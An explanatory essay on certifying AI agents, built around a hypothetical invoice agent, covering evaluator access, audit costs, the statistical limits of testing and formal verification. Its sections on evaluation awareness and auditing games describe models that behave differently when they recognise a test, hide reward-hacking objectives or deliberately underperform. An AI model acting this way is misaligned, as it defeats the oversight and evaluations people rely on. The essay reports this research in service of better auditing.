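OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except in places marked in the text. METR also says it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected its judgment in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. Any reviewer faces this pressure if a company can decline the next review.

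The investigation established much of what had happened, but its scope did not include why. The Decoder reported that, according to METR, a full inquiry that included the causes in training could take weeks or months. A certifier deciding whether to restore a suspended certificate would need that longer inquiry, because a developer cannot show that it has removed a cause it has not found.

### Evaluators inside the companies

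In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month, both companies and four others signed a White House document containing a voluntary commitment to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported.

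Anthropic says its embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training, talk to staff and see how the company builds and deploys its models. It first chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, though it says money for such work should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

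More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking for firmer terms. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that the signatories want companies to admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as the companies' own safety staff and leave them full editorial control. California's governor has asked experts to recommend whether the state should require companies developing the most powerful AI to have embedded evaluators.

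The arrangement soon led to a dispute at OpenAI. CNBC (2026) reported in October that the company had dismissed three employees. A spokesperson said they had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Nobody outside the company has the evidence to settle the matter. Whichever account is right, interviews are less useful if employees think they could lose their jobs for answering candidly. A contract for a review should therefore state what staff may tell the reviewers and promise that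 the company will not punish them for doing so.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the organizations would get some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data and versions of models saved during training. The details in the table come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter article by thezvi that quotes the announcements at length.

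| Organization | Task | Time and terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader review of monitoring is still under discussion |
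| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo has negotiated some useful protections. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

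thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, they can talk only to certain staff, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. All three dismissed employees also see the agreements as a retreat. The criticism is fair if the standard is an employee's access, though Apollo's team will still have more time and better records than METR had in August.

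Apollo's assessment also comes closest to AAL-2. It will last for months and draw on training data, unreleased models, monitoring records and conversations with staff. However, it covers only one type of danger, while AAL-2 also covers how the company makes decisions.

### What one review would cost

All these plans depend on a small number of people. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, while the leading laboratories employ thousands and have raised tens of billions of dollars. METR announced funding commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year and announced a $40 million funding round. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reported that AVERI, the auditing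 institute behind the assurance levels, had raised $7.5 million at its launch and was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff.

A review needs people with very different skills, so money alone will not be enough. Jefferson Public Radio reports that guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, list privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety among the subjects evaluators must understand. Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire specialist subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit.

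They also offer cost estimates, which they call very uncertain. An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Auditing at AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year.

The following estimate, in person-months, is for reviewing an architecture, not a whole company. It assumes that the documents are complete, the developer answers questions within days, and one round of corrections is enough. For the frontier developer, it also assumes gray-box access. The 24 person-months for its models match the size of Apollo's engagement, and the other figures are rough judgments.

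| Work | Invoice agent | General-purpose agent from a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the scope and reading the documents | 1 | 4 |
| Hazard analysis and safety case | 2 | 6 |
| Inspecting code, permissions and the release process | 1.5 | 8 |
| Testing the models and, at the frontier developer, checking training records | 2 | 24 |
| Checking the corrections | 1 | 4 |
| Decision by people who did not examine the system | 0.5 | 2 |
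| Total | 8 | 48 |

Three people could review the invoice agent in about four months, including a month for the company to make corrections. If a person-month costs $30,000 with overheads, the staff would cost $240,000. That is a lot for a small software company, which may prefer a lighter and quicker examination such as AIUC-1.

Reviewing the frontier agent would take eight people about seven months, again including a month for corrections. Staff would cost $1.44 million. If the reviewers also used as much computing as METR did in August, the total would be about $1.84 million. A frontier developer can easily afford the review, but few people are available to do it. Even if METR had 50 staff who did nothing else, they could complete only about 12 such reviews a year.

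AI systems can also change a lot in seven months. During the three-week pilot at OpenAI, the company was already expanding the monitoring system that METR and Redwood had come to examine. If a developer replaced only the model in its agent, the certifier could keep much of its work on the code, but it would have to repeat the model tests and the decision, which make up 26 of the 48 person-months. A developer that releases a new model every few months would need reviewers almost permanently. Reviewers would save time if they could follow the next model during training.

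## What tests and inspection can show about a trained model

Testing the models takes up half of the estimated work on the frontier agent, because reviewers cannot work out how a trained model behaves from its design. The design of a neural network specifies the layers of arithmetic and how they connect, but the behavior also depends on the weights, which come from training. For example, a network with one weight could check invoices by subtracting the amount on the order from the amount on the invoice, multiplying the difference by the weight, and stopping the payment if the result is above zero. With a weight of 2, the network stops invoices that ask for too much. Changing the weight to −2 makes it pay those and stop invoices that ask for too little, even though the design is the same.

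Large models can differ in the same way. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B. Some flatter every user, some invent citations about AI safety, and some subtly favor Russia's interests when discussing policy. All 56 have the same architecture, so a certifier who approved one based on its architecture would have approved them all. To tell them apart, the certifier has to test the models, look inside them, or prove something about them.

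### How much a clean test shows

Suppose a certifier gives the invoice agent n test invoices and it handles all of them correctly. If the agent fails on a fraction p of invoices, and the tests are independent, the chance of a run without failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The certifier wants to know how large p could be without making such a run very unlikely. Taking 5 percent as "very unlikely" gives:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

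Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5 percent of runs of n tests would be clean. After a clean run, the certifier can therefore give 3/n as an upper limit on the failure rate with 95 percent confidence.

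A refund agent that rejects all 500 fraudulent requests in a test could still accept as many as 1 in 167 such requests in use. To show that an agent fails on no more than 1 task in 100,000, the certifier needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. Even then, an agent that does a million tasks a year could fail ten times a year or never, and the certifier could not tell which from the test.

One failure among the trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the certifier would need around 474,000 trials to support the same claim. The company will probably prefer to correct the fault and try again, but the count then has to start from zero because a correction can introduce a new fault. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) sees no way to gain confidence in a correction except to run the software for a long time without a failure.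 This matters even more for a trained model because its developer usually corrects it with further training, which changes weights that the model also uses for invoices it already handled well.

The certifier can run far fewer trials by testing the agent only on false invoices. If 1 invoice in 1,000 is false, a random sample of 300,000 contains about 300 false ones, so the certifier could test the agent on 300 false invoices instead. If the agent catches them all, its miss rate on false invoices is at most 1 percent, which again means at most 1 missed false invoice per 100,000 invoices. This works only if the certifier knows how common false invoices are and has 300 that resemble those the customer will receive. The test also does not cover mistakes on genuine invoices, such as paying one twice.

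### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Some systems have to be far more reliable than an invoice agent. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to test flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Software with that failure rate would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it failed. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years to see a failure.

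Engineers have tried to shorten testing by recording how the failure rate falls as they remove faults, then extrapolating to predict how reliable the program will become. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent as programmers removed six faults. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the flight requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

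The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so later testing finds less. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost 12-fold, but the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

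A developer might instead cite its good record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for someone who starts with no opinion of the developer's methods, the chance that the next product succeeds after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten safe releases would leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next one falls short. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a model that its developer advertises as a large advance. Combining a good record with a long clean test helps, but Littlewood and Strigini found the improvement too small to close the gap.

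According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing to validate systems at its most demanding level, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Failure rates can still support more modest claims. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warns that a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where it could have measured reliability. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If a system made one decision a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could expect to check the one-in-a-billion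 requirement in a little over a year.

The invoice agent is closer to that exception than to an autopilot. Hundreds of copies can process test invoices at once, and customers can tolerate a few mistakes a year if another safeguard limits what each one costs. Marking is likely to be the slow part, since somebody has to establish the right answer to every test.

### When the tests differ from real use

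The rule of three holds only if the trials are representative of the agent's real work. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same software can be much more reliable for one customer than for another, and that engineers have no method for converting a result from one setting to another. Suppose 2 percent of a hospital's invoices are handwritten, the certifier tested only printed ones, and the agent fails on 1 in 1,000 handwritten invoices. The handwritten invoices alone add 2 failures per 100,000 invoices, twice the limit the certifier reported.

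The trials also have to be independent. A certifier who cannot find 300,000 real invoices may have a model write 1,000 variations on each of 300 examples. If the agent's success depends mainly on the type of invoice, the variations add little evidence, and the effective sample size is closer to 300 than 300,000.

Adversaries cause more trouble than either of these. In the safety case example, all 200 attempts to plant hidden instructions failed. The rule of three would put the success rate of such attempts below 1.5 percent, but that figure describes only the attempts these testers made. A thief who finds an attack that works will reuse it and may sell it to others. The success rate can then jump from near zero to near 100 percent with no change in the agent.

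For deliberate attacks, the certifier should therefore report the testers' effort, including their skills, hours and knowledge of the system. A buyer learns more from the six hours that experts needed to get around GPT-5.5's safeguards than from the share of their attempts that failed. A long unsuccessful attack by skilled people suggests that the next attacker will also need a lot of time or a new idea, but it does not give a probability of failure.

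### Models that recognize a test

If a model recognizes a test and behaves differently because of it, the results also show only how the model behaves when tested. It might follow the rules because it predicts that someone will check, or break them because it treats actions in a simulation as having no consequences.

Researchers measure this ability, called evaluation awareness, by showing a model transcripts from tests and from real use and asking which are which. The usual score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. In 2025 Needham and colleagues tested nine frontier models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

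In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and tests. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and compiled 20 questions, four from the earlier study and 16 new ones, such as whether the output would serve a user or go to an evaluator. For each model, they selected the combination of up to five questions that worked best on a fifth of the transcripts. The 12 models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored highest.

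The rise from 0.83 to 0.89 does not reliably measure progress, because the two groups used different transcripts and chose their questions differently. Li and colleagues found that such choices can matter more than the differences between models. For example, every judge they tried rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those by other models. Which model wrote a transcript explained about 11 percent of the variation in the ratings. Part of a model's score may therefore reflect sensitivity to other models' writing style.

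These scores also measure what a model can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what it would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly, which nobody has tested. Evidence about unprompted recognition comes from models that write out their reasoning. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test more often as training went on, rising from 20 to 80 percent of cases. These figures may be too low, because a model can notice a test without writing about it.

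Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a problem because it can change the model's behavior. Several groups have found signals inside models that correspond to this awareness, and strengthening or removing those signals changed how the models behaved in safety tests.

Suppose a model completes 300,000 trials without a failure, but recognizes 90 percent of them as tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Only the other 30,000 trials provide evidence about its behavior at work, so the upper limit on its failure rate there is 1 in 10,000, ten times the figure the certifier would have reported. If the model recognizes every trial, the results provide no such evidence.

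The certifier can make it harder for the agent to recognize a test by using a customer's past invoices and connecting the agent to a copy of the payment service that moves no money. This is easier for the invoice agent than for most systems, because its real work is repetitive and the certifier can copy it closely. It is much harder to stage a convincing opportunity for an office agent to steal a trade secret. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a recognition score next to each safety result, so that readers know how far to trust the result. Checks on real work after release would also help, because they would eventually expose a model that behaves well only in tests.

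### Searching for a hidden objective

If a model can behave well whenever it suspects a test, auditors might learn more by looking for the cause of its behavior. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in 2025 with a model they had deliberately made faulty. Developers often use a second model to score answers during training, and the scoring has flaws. Marks and colleagues trained their model to exploit such flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams, who did not know what the model had been trained to do, to find out what was wrong with it.

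Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts. The result supports giving auditors deeper access, although four teams are too few to tell whether access or skill made the difference.

People can play this game only once, because afterward they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built an AI agent that could investigate the same model many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the objective in 13 percent of its attempts. It tended to settle on an early theory and stop looking for others. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Tools for looking inside the model and for searching its training data were key to finding the objective. The researchers had used this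 game while developing the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

Testing from the outside has worked less well in replications. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar, publicly downloadable model. After they trained it to hide its objective, simple methods that relied only on its output failed. They found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the model exploited the scoring flaws. They did not run a game with auditors, so they could not tell whether auditors would have understood the pattern without already knowing the objective.

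The 56 AuditBench models allow a broader comparison because together they cover 14 hidden behaviors, which they learned in different ways. An investigating agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behavior and succeeded if any was right.

| Investigation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation, all models | 35.5% |
| Best tool (another AI writes many varied openings for the model to continue), all models | 58.0% |
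| Average over all tools, easiest group of models | 51.3% |
| Average over all tools, hardest group of models | 22.2% |

The models that were easiest to audit had learned their behavior from documents describing it, while the hardest had learned it from examples and then gone through a stricter form of training against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool improved the agent's results by more than about two percentage points over ordinary conversation, and most made them worse.

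Looking inside the models helped in some cases. One hidden behavior was to criticize AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. In one group of models, the agent identified this behavior in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can often name. Across all models, though, tools of this kind did worse than the best methods that used only the output. Sometimes they produced the right evidence but the agent failed to use it. For example, the autoencoder showed features about competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, yet the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

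This seems to conflict with the earlier game, in which looking inside the model was key to winning. But the models and tools were different, and Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. A stronger investigator might make better use of the same evidence. Success depended heavily on how the model had learned its behavior. This is their most important result for a certifier, because nobody knows which of these groups a real model with a hidden objective would resemble.

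Some models might hide an ability instead of an objective. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked auditors which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly at first, and two after they were allowed to train the models further. With one team and five models, the experiment cannot provide a reliable error rate, but it shows that careful auditors can both miss deliberate underperformance and accuse honest models of it.

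If auditors search a model for a hidden objective and find nothing, the probability that it has one falls, and a certifier can estimate by how much. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and auditors would find it 58 percent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to 0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9), or about 4.5 percent. If they would find it only 22 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 8 percent. The initial 10 percent is an assumption, and nobody has a good way to measure it for a real model.

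A certifier can at least test its own auditors. It could regularly give them a mix of ordinary models and models with planted behaviors, then publish how many planted behaviors they catch and how often they raise false alarms. Planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that develop by accident, so the published catch rate would probably overstate how well the auditors do in real audits. Customers would still be better informed than if they had to assume that experts find every problem.

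### What a proof can cover

Formal verification covers every input in a defined set, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. For example, if an artificial neuron calculates 2x − y, with x between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, its result cannot fall below 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. If any result above zero stops a payment, all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges will stop it.

Verification programs carry such ranges through a network layer by layer. The ranges usually become wider than the range of values the network can produce, and after many layers they may be too wide to prove anything. The program can then split the problem into cases according to which neurons are active. In a common type of network, each neuron is either active or inactive, so 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Good programs rule out most of these without checking each one, but the work can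 still grow very quickly with the size of the network.

In 2017 researchers at Stanford verified properties of experimental neural networks for preventing collisions between aircraft. Each network had five inputs and 300 neurons. One property was that the network always advises a sharp right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, within stated ranges of distance, speed and angle. Such a result is close to what a certifier would want, because it concerns safety and covers a whole class of situations.

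Researchers have since verified image classifiers with millions of weights, but for much narrower properties. A typical proof shows that the network will give a particular photograph the same label as long as no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. The proof does not show that the label is right, and it does not apply to other photographs.

No comparable proof appears to exist for the general behavior of a frontier language model. One obstacle is size, since such models have many billions of weights. Faster computers would help with that, but not with the other obstacle, which is that a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove and nobody has an exact definition of "false invoice" or "misleading answer".

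In 2024 a group including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed a different, proof-based approach to assurance called "guaranteed safe AI". Developers would write a mathematical model of the part of the world that an AI system affects, and a specification of which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier would then check that the system's actions meet the specification, ideally with a proof. The AI itself could remain too complicated to understand. For example, it might write a control program and a proof that the program is safe, and a small, well-tested checker would accept or reject the proof.

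Critics doubt that anyone can write an accurate enough model of the world. Littlewood and Strigini raised a version of this objection in 1993. They thought better techniques could greatly reduce mistakes in proofs. But a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. A bridge builder can allow for such errors by making the bridge stronger than the calculations require. Software has no obvious equivalent of this extra strength. They thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of no such problem at the time.

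Engineers have since made progress on small problems. They have proved, for instance, that seL4, an operating system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The critics' objection remains strong for an agent that deals with people, because a model of the world would have to predict how people respond to what the agent writes.

For the invoice agent, engineers could prove that the payment service never pays without the matching order, delivery record and account number. The proof would hold for every invoice, including ones a thief designs after studying the system, and whether or not the models recognize a test. It would not show that the goods arrived, because an employee may have recorded a delivery by mistake or for a bribe.

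## What the certificate can say, and when it lapses

By the end of its review, the certifier of the invoice agent has inspected the payment code, tested two models and accepted a few assumptions it could not check. It now has to turn this into a statement customers can rely on. Accountants do something similar when they write SOC 2 reports on cloud hosts and other companies that handle customers' data.

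According to the Journal of Accountancy, a SOC 2 report contains a description of the company's system, management's assertion about that description and the company's controls, and the accountant's opinion on both. Controls are measures such as access rights and the approval of software changes. According to *SOC 2*, a page on the software-quality site arc42, a Type I report covers whether the controls are suitably designed at a specific date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of at least three months, typically six to twelve.

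A certificate for an architecture resembles a Type I report. It can show that the invoice agent's design includes human approval above $2,000, but not that anyone at a customer's office read the invoices over the following six months.

To test the assumption that approvers read the invoices, the certifier would need something like a Type II report on one customer. The certifier could check whether a person had approved every payment above $2,000 and how long each invoice had been on the screen. If most approvals came within two seconds, the assumption would be false.

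KirkpatrickPrice's *What is a SOC 2 Audit?*, a guide from an accounting firm that sells these audits, says that Type II auditors examine a sample of days. If a customer with a backlog raises the approval threshold on 5 days out of 180, an auditor who samples 25 days has a 47 percent chance of missing all five. For the invoice agent, a program could check every payment in the log instead. KirkpatrickPrice advises new clients to start with a Type I report and move to Type II in the next audit period, and an AI certifier could follow the same order.

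### What auditors state and what people hear

Accountants also offer different levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, an accountant gathers enough evidence to give an opinion on whether the company's account is right. The accountant has high confidence in this opinion but not certainty, since a clever fraud can still escape notice. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work, mostly asking questions and comparing figures, and states only that nothing came to light to suggest the account was wrong. In a third kind of engagement, the accountant carries out an agreed list of checks and reports the results without drawing any conclusion.

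Brundage and colleagues call the lowest of their AI Assurance Levels "limited assurance" and give a sample conclusion for a three-week evaluation: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Many readers would remember this as "the system cannot help with cyberattacks". But auditors who had looked for one afternoon could truthfully write the same words, so how long auditors searched and what access they had matter as much as what they found.

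A positive statement can mislead too. In the sample conclusion for the next level, the auditors say they reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. The public would probably take this to mean that the model is safe to release, although the procedure may have been too weak.

Financial auditors call this the expectation gap. An auditor's opinion is only that the accounts contain no material misstatement, but many investors assume a clean audit rules out fraud or means the company is in good health. With SOC 2, accountants avoid some of this confusion by limiting who reads the report. A company can share it with customers, regulators, suppliers and directors, but broader use is restricted (CPA Practice Advisor, 2017). An AI developer will want to put its certificate on its website, so the wording has to work for people who read only the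 first line.

### Which claims the evidence can support

A certifier can avoid many misunderstandings by matching each claim to a method that can support it.

| Claim | What a certifier can do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions: the agent cannot change supplier records | Settle it by inspection | The database enforces the rule in ordinary code; examiners can read the settings and attempt a change |
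| Isolation: the agent can reach only the listed systems | Settle it by inspection | Examiners can trace the network connections and shared files, then try to get past the barriers |
| Logging: the system records every payment and tool call | Settle it by inspection | Examiners can read the code that writes the log and confirm that the agent has no right to alter it |
| Approval: no large payment leaves without a person's consent | Settle it by inspection | The payment service holds the money whatever the models write |
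| Error rate: the models miss fewer than a stated share of false invoices | Set a limit by testing | The result holds only for invoices like those in the test |
| Resistance to known attacks | Set a limit by testing | Testers can repeat known attacks and report their effort, but cannot try attacks that nobody has invented |
| Aims: the model has no harmful goal | Not establish it by any present method | Many different aims can produce the same good behavior, and auditors still miss goals that researchers plant on purpose |
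| Safety in every use | Not establish it by any present method | Nobody can list every use, and a failure in an untested one would disprove the claim |

Isolation is the least certain of the claims that inspection can settle. OpenAI meant to isolate the test agents that later attacked Hugging Face. Examiners can inspect the connections between systems, but they have to search for ones the designers never intended. The certificate should list the routes they checked.

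A developer can sometimes replace a claim that nobody can establish with one that an inspector can check. For example, instead of claiming that an agent will not deceive the approver, which depends on the model's aims, the developer can claim that the approver sees the original invoice whatever the agent writes, which an inspector can confirm from the code. The second claim is weaker, but it gives the buyer much of the protection the first was meant to provide.

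### A certificate for the invoice agent

Suppose the company has fixed the flaws that reviewers found in release 3.2, added code that matches payments to orders, and submitted the result as release 3.3. The certificate might then read as follows (the figures are invented).

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claims | 1. The payment service pays an invoice only if the checker model has approved it and it matches an order, a delivery record and the supplier's account number. |
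| | 2. The service adds up payments to one supplier over seven days. Above $2,000 it waits for a person's approval, and above $10,000 it refuses to pay. |
| | 3. With 95 percent confidence, the two models together miss fewer than 0.21 percent of false invoices of the six types tested. |
| | 4. Two specialists spent 80 hours trying to cause a wrong payment with hidden instructions and did not succeed. |
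| Scope | Release 3.3 in its standard configuration, with the named versions of both models and version 14 of the instructions. Only trained finance staff use it. Invoices without a purchase order are outside the scope. |
| Evidence | Inspection of the payment code and database permissions; checks at the customer's site; a test with 3,000 false invoices, two of which got past both models. The specialists had read both models' instructions. |
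| Assumptions | Supplier records were correct at installation. Staff record only deliveries that arrived. Approvers read the invoice. The laboratories' version labels are accurate. |
| Residual risks | An employee who records false deliveries could get up to $2,000 a week paid to one supplier without a second person's approval. New kinds of forgery or attack may get past both models. |
| Expiry | 12 months after issue. Any claim lapses earlier if its conditions change. |

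The four claims differ in strength. Claims 1 and 2 are positive opinions, because examiners can read the code that enforces them. Claim 4 is closer to limited assurance, so it includes how many hours the testers spent and what they knew about the system. For claim 3, the certifier observed two misses in 3,000 trials, or 0.07 percent. The 95 percent upper confidence limit after two failures in n trials is about 6.3/n, or 0.21 percent for 3,000 trials.

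Compare a vaguer certificate for the same product: "InvoiceAgent: Certified Safe AI. Passed rigorous independent testing. Assurance level: High. Valid for 2026."

The certifier could defend most of those words, but a reader would draw several wrong conclusions from them. A large customer whose special version has no checker would think the certificate covered that version. Someone who saw "High" would take it as a grade for safety rather than thoroughness. A buyer in December would assume the tests still applied, even if the company had replaced the agent's model in May.

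The word "safe" could do the most damage. A finance manager who believes the agent is safe may tell approvers to spend less time on each invoice. The certificate would then weaken their review, a safeguard the certifier assumed was working.

### Changes approved in advance

The model certificate covers one version of a product that its developer will want to keep improving. Medical device makers have the same problem. In the United States, they generally need a new authorization before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For devices that use AI, the Food and Drug Administration can now approve planned changes together with the device, through a "predetermined change control plan".

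FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts of a plan, and FDA (2025) kept all three when it reissued the guidance. The manufacturer first lists the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining a model on new data from the same kind of patients. It then describes how it will make and test each change, including which data it will use and what result counts as a pass. Lastly, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.

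FDA recommends that the plan include only a few changes, each specific enough to test, and the device must keep its intended use. If a retrained model fails its test, or the manufacturer otherwise departs from the plan, the manufacturer will probably need a new authorization. Selling the changed device without one can be illegal, and the agency can have it seized. Changing the plan itself generally requires another review. The label should tell users that the device has a plan and that updates may change how it performs.

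The invoice company could propose a similar plan, asking for permission to replace the agent's model with a successor from the same laboratory if the new model and the checker together miss no more than two of 3,000 false invoices. The company would have to use new invoices for each test.

The plan would also need to require the company to report every attempt to the certifier, including failures, because repeated attempts raise the chance of passing by luck. A pair of models with a true miss rate of 0.21 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing this test. If the company tries ten such pairs, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

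One weakness in the comparison with medical devices is that a manufacturer that retrains its own model knows what it changed, while the invoice company knows only what the laboratory discloses. "Replace the model with its successor" is also not a very specific change. A plan is still reasonable for this agent because the payment code limits how much money a worse model could lose. Such a plan would be much harder to justify for an agent whose main safeguard is the model's own judgment.

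### The EU's test for unplanned changes

Under the EU AI Act, a change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system counts as new and needs another assessment. A customer that makes such a change legally becomes the system's provider and takes on the provider's duties.

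*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), an issue paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's staff start using it for internal promotions, feed it attendance records and add a feature that analyzes videos of candidates. These changes are likely to count as substantial under the Act. It is less clear whether a change is substantial if the retailer only extends the system to all its advertised jobs, or lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, much depends on whether the first assessment allowed for that change.

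Providers have a reason to describe future changes broadly at the start, since that could spare them reassessments later. A certifier should accept a broad description only if the certifier's tests cover every change it describes.

A change to one system can also make another, unchanged system work less well. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to raise the alarm when a patient deteriorates. The second system sets its alarm thresholds using the first one's risk scores. An update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm may now work less well because its developer validated it with the old scores. The update is probably not substantial when judged alone. The certifier of the invoice agent should retest both models together whenever the company replaces either one.

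Schnurr wants to exempt routine updates from the rule so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. CERRE's corporate members, including Apple and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series of papers, and such companies would gain from a lenient rule. But Schnurr also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one, which would close the most obvious loophole.

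The European Commission had not issued its guidelines on substantial modification when the paper appeared in June 2026. The postponement to December 2027 covers high-risk systems classified by their use, while those in regulated products have until August 2028, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's summary, *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. An agent that pays invoices is probably not high-risk under the Act, but its certifier could still use the Act's test for substantial modification.

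### Findings that lapse automatically

Under the EU test, an assessment stands until someone decides that a change was substantial. Brundage and colleagues propose instead that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and define which changes are material. When a condition no longer holds, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until auditors have reviewed the change.

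They also want auditors to check different things at different intervals. A company's governance changes slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A new release or a serious incident should prompt its own review. Software should monitor settings and model behavior all the time.

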